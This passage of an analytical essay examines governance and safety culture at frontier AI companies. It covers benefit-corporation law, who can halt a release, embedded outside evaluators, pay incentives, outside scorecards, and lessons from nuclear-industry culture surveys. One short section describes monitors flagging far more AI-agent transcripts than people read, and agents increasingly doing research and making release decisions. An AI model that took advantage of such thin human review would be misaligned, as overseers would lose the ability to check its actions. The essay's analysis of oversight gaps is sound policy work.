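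Employees may not know who makes safety decisions. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind named three councils that could review its models in one version of its safety framework, but referred only to an "appropriate governance function" in the next. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it still unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of Google DeepMind's executives.

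A company can easily give up its legal status as a benefit corporation. xAI became one in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025. Someone who joined in 2023 because of the company's public purpose could have worked there for a year after the change without knowing that the legal commitment had ended.

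### What a stock-market listing changes

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. When Anthropic listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the threshold fell from $30 billion to $2 million, which a few well-paid researchers could reach with their own shares.

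Shareholders who sued directors for putting profit ahead of the public interest would probably lose. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Other shareholders could also sue, claiming that the company had given up too much profit. People who own no shares can't sue to enforce the directors' duty, although it exists partly for their benefit.

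A stock market listing also lets employees quickly see how a cautious decision affects the value of their shares. If Anthropic's shares fell by 1% on news of a delayed model, shareholders would lose about $15 billion on paper, and an employee with $4 million of shares would lose $40,000 that day. She could find the delay harder to support even if she cared a great deal about safety. Before the listing, she might not have learned of any loss until the next funding round.

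Employees gain some information when their company is publicly listed, because it has to report its finances every quarter and tell investors about serious risks. They can compare these legally required disclosures with what managers say internally. For example, if executives say a delay will be very expensive, employees can check that claim against the next quarterly report.

### Whether benefit corporations behave differently

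There is little evidence that the benefit corporation form changes how companies behave. In 2015, the law professor J. Haskell Murray checked early benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten had published the public benefit report that state law required. Publishing the report is easy, but many of the companies were tiny and may not have known they had to. Delaware requires only a report to shareholders every two years, so the public and employees without shares have no right to see a private company's report.

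Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two public benefit corporations among the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, and they have the two highest grades for governance. This is weak evidence that the legal form improves governance, because the reviewers considered company structure when grading it. Founders who worry about safety are also more likely to choose a special structure, so their companies might have been more careful without it.

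A better test would follow companies that became or stopped being benefit corporations. If xAI had cut its safety work soon after giving up that status, while similar companies had not cut theirs, the status might have helped protect that work. But the owners might instead have given up the status because they already cared less about the public. Employees could provide useful evidence by saying whether anyone mentioned the public benefit when the company made hard decisions.

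### Authority to stop a release

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions and ensures that safety work has enough resources. Stelling and colleagues found no executive with a comparably defined role at the other 11 companies. But the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a founder who has the standing to stop a launch but also has a large fortune in the company's shares.

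OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, reviews test results and recommends what to do, but management can decide without it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power, which would give the group a veto. OpenAI could reasonably reply that someone has to be accountable for the decision, and that a committee with a veto may block useful products because nobody would blame it for the lost benefits.

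A middle course is to let leaders overrule the group but require them to explain each decision to staff, much as companies do when leaders overrule an error budget. Employees, who would otherwise know only that the group exists, would then see each conflict and how it ended. If the group objected to ten releases in a year and management overruled it nine times, staff could judge for themselves how much influence the group has.

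At most of these companies, ordinary employees can object to a release but can't stop it. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start handing some release decisions to AI agents, because people have become the slowest part of the process. Anthropic's monitoring systems already flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The right to halt a release is of little use to employees who never see the evidence for halting it.

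### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to have outside evaluators work inside the companies and assess their safety. The following month, Anthropic began to keep its promise by giving METR's staff access similar to an employee's.

An outside evaluator who is given access and finds a dangerous fault can tell the company and perhaps the public, but nothing announced so far appears to let her stop a release. Her influence therefore depends on whether she can publish what she finds. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all 12 companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The Future of Life Institute adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, who might soften a report to keep the work.

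Embedded evaluators could still change what employees believe. A researcher with a concern can talk to someone on site who understands the technology and whose promotion doesn't depend on the researcher's manager. If the evaluator raises the concern and the company acts, the researcher's colleagues may hear about it. But OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October could make others nervous about talking to an evaluator.

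The AI safety accord that companies signed at the White House in 2026 is voluntary. It may encourage companies to improve their own controls, but the government can't use it to force a company to give up a profitable release.

| Who | Power over a profitable release | Grounds | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Can halt it | Safety and security | None apparent |
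| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can replace directors, who could stop it | Humanity's long-term benefit | Has chosen directors |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive | The safety framework | None apparent |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Can advise against it | Test results and remaining risk | None apparent |
| Embedded evaluators | Can report on it | Whatever access the company grants | METR gained access to Anthropic in October 2026 |

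### Pay and promotion

While safety committees act on a few large decisions, pay and promotion affect thousands of small ones, such as whether an engineer runs a two-day test that will make her miss a deadline. In the earlier example, she had a selfish reason to run the test only if she was more than 80% sure that her manager put safety first. Suppose the company gives her 4 points of credit for every required test she completes, whether or not she meets the deadline. Her break-even point falls to 48%, because 10 × (1 − p) − 4 equals 2.5 × p when p is 0.48.

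Some large companies have tied pay to security or safety. In 2024, after hackers had broken into US officials' email accounts, Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review. It also tied a third of the individual performance portion of its top executives' bonuses to their work on cybersecurity. The same year, Boeing made safety and quality count for 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft business. No frontier AI company appears to have published comparable terms.

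Bonuses for low incident numbers discourage reporting, so it is safer to reward work that others can inspect, such as a thorough test report or an account of a near miss that is detailed enough for another team to learn from. Managers could also credit employees for raising concerns that turned out to be mistaken, as long as the concerns were reasonable at the time.

Promotions are usually more visible to colleagues than bonuses. If the people who rise fastest are those who shipped on time and argued least, colleagues will notice, even if safety is a formal review criterion. A company could check for this pattern fairly easily by comparing the careers of employees who had delayed a launch with those of similar employees who hadn't. Zohar's experiments showed that supervisors also influence perceptions through ordinary conversation, so changing the pay rules alone may achieve little.

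### How outsiders score AI companies' culture

Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they took mainly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% at Cohere to 34% at Anthropic. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%.

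Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, which covers training and everyday attention to risk. Nvidia scored highest, with 75%, for holding safety drills and interviewing its engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic got 50% for requiring regular training in information security. xAI also got 50%, partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Such a survey would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether employees think profit comes before safety.

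On speak-up culture, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. The paper also reports that eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower, which can't be right, because these five scored higher and that leaves only seven.

For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators at nine companies and sent them a questionnaire, which five answered. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies in six areas. One area, governance, covers a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and how it has treated people who raised concerns.

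| Company | Governance in the framework study | Speak-up culture in the framework study | Governance in the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 90% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | 25% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or lower | C− |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or lower | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 75% | F |

xAI's results look contradictory, but the two projects measured different things. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had promised in their frameworks, and they warn that such promises may not reflect practice. xAI promised protection for whistleblowers there, which was enough for 75%. The Index's reviewers also looked for a public whistleblowing policy, which xAI doesn't have.

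OpenAI scored only 25% for speaking up because its framework contains no promise against retaliation. But OpenAI makes that promise in its separate policy on raising concerns, which gives employees the same written protection as if it were in the framework. The Future of Life Institute gave that policy ten out of ten for its list of prohibited forms of retaliation.

Neither project measures culture directly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on documented practices, and it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Its reviewers noticed gaps between policy and conduct. They marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticizing the company, even though its written whistleblowing policy was reasonably good.

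The grades also hide disagreement among reviewers, because each is an average and the individual grades are confidential. Two Bs produce the same result as an A and a C. The institute isn't a neutral judge either. It organised a statement against building superintelligence, and another part of the Index records whether companies endorsed it.

Anthropic's scores in the framework study are for the version that still contained its commitment to pause. Anthropic later removed that commitment, and the Index's panel took the removal into account when it gave the company a B− for safety frameworks. One reviewer thought the removal had undermined such frameworks across the industry.

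### How the nuclear industry assesses culture

Nuclear regulators have tried for decades to find out what employees believe about safety, partly because of safety failures that happened when they didn't know. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The owner had persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to let it postpone a shutdown for inspection. The commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The commission later changed its rules so that a badly performing plant may need an independent assessment of its safety culture.

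Britain's nuclear regulator commissioned a questionnaire that plants could use to compare themselves with one another. *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* describes how Siegl, Clarke and colleagues built it. They interviewed workers, then asked 14 people to think aloud as they filled in a draft. Participants kept saying that their answers depended on which managers they had in mind, so the researchers wrote separate statements about senior leaders and line managers. A survey of an AI company could do the same to avoid some of the confusion over whom "this company" refers to.

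The final version has 60 statements, which the researchers chose from a survey answered in April 2023 by 3,480 workers at 15 of Britain's 17 licensed nuclear organisations. These are some of the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the statements are about | Average score |
|---|---|
| Workers' readiness to question unsafe practices | 4.33 |
| Line managers act as they speak on safety | 4.28 |
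| Workers feel safe raising concerns | 3.81 |
| Senior leaders act as they speak on safety | 3.59 |
| Confidence that the organisation will act on concerns | 3.44 |
| People at all levels answer for unsafe behaviour | 3.40 |

Workers' confidence that the organisation will act is the measure most relevant to profit and the public interest, because it covers whether managers deal with a concern even when it conflicts with productivity. It is also among the lowest scores. Workers were more confident that they could safely raise a concern than that anyone would act on it, so a plant that only promised not to punish people for speaking up would be addressing the smaller problem.

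To check whether the scores reflected safety performance, Siegl and colleagues compared them with ratings by 67 of the regulator's inspectors, who had assessed the organisations on 11 safety indicators. Organisations that inspectors rated highly scored better on all six main parts of the questionnaire. The researchers left out accident figures, partly because reporting habits differ between organisations.

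This is better validation than the Ethical Climate Questionnaire has had, but it doesn't show that a good culture prevents accidents. Inspectors talk to staff and may pick up the same impressions workers report in the survey. With only 15 organisations, a few unusual ones could also skew the comparison. Siegl and colleagues advise using the questionnaire alongside interviews and other evidence, and testing it again before using it outside Britain's nuclear industry.

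### Requiring similar evidence from AI developers

Wasil and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that they keep the chance of a disaster below a set limit. Most of the evidence would be technical, including tests of how a model behaves and studies of how it works internally. Developers would also provide evidence about their organisation, including its safety culture, information security and emergency readiness.

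Evidence about culture is useful because nobody can verify that a risk is very small by waiting for accidents. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major disaster from AI-enabled biological weapons. If that limit applied to each release, a developer would need about 300,000 releases without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. A regulator therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, and needs to know whether the people who produced it felt free to report bad news. A test result is weaker evidence if the team that ran the test thought a failure would cost them their bonuses.

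A good culture score can't make up for a missing test, because staff may sincerely believe that safety comes first at a company whose models nobody knows how to control. A poor score is more useful, since it gives the regulator a reason to examine the company's other evidence more closely.

Such surveys may also become less useful as AI agents take over more of the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that around 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Surveys cover only people, who may know little about how carefully the agents work. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to the US government how much reviewing and decision-making they have handed to agents. A regulator could use those figures to judge how much the respondents to a climate survey could have known.

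### Whether companies would learn to score well

When a measure affects a company's income, the company is tempted to raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Shortly before a staff survey, for example, managers could remind employees that a bad result would hurt the share price, or hold a well-publicised safety week. They could also delay the survey until the company's loudest critics had left.

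Suppose a regulator requires a minimum score. A company could reach it by fixing its problems for $40 million or by coaching its staff for $1 million. If inspectors have a probability d of detecting the coaching, and would then fine the company $100 million, the expected cost of cheating is

1 + 100 × d

in millions of dollars. Cheating is cheaper unless d is above 39%. The regulator can raise d by interviewing employees in private, or make cheating less attractive with a larger fine. It could also remove the minimum score and use the survey only to decide where to look. That leaves less reason to cheat, though a company might still want to keep inspectors away.

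In the British survey, workers gave very high scores to their own vigilance and willingness to question things. Organisations that inspectors rated highest scored no better on those statements than organisations with middling ratings, but the two groups differed on senior leadership, accountability and reporting. People may rate themselves more generously than they rate their bosses, so a regulator should probably give more weight to what employees say about management.

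Asking about events also makes it harder for a company to coach its employees' answers. Employees may agree out of politeness that "safety is a priority here." If a survey instead asks whether their team has delayed a release in the past year because of a test result, an inspector can compare the answers with the release records. A company could still cheat by staging a few minor delays, but it would have to fool the engineers who knew how minor they were.

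A company's efforts to score well on an employee survey can occasionally do some good, because acting on employees' concerns may be the simplest way to get them to say that managers do so. This works only if the people who run the survey are independent of the company and publish separate results for each department, including the safety team.

British inspectors already knew the plants well when they rated them, so researchers could compare their ratings with the workers' answers. AI companies have no such inspectors yet. METR's staff at Anthropic could be a rough substitute if they rated how the company handles safety before seeing any employee survey results, and if Anthropic let them publish both the ratings and the results.
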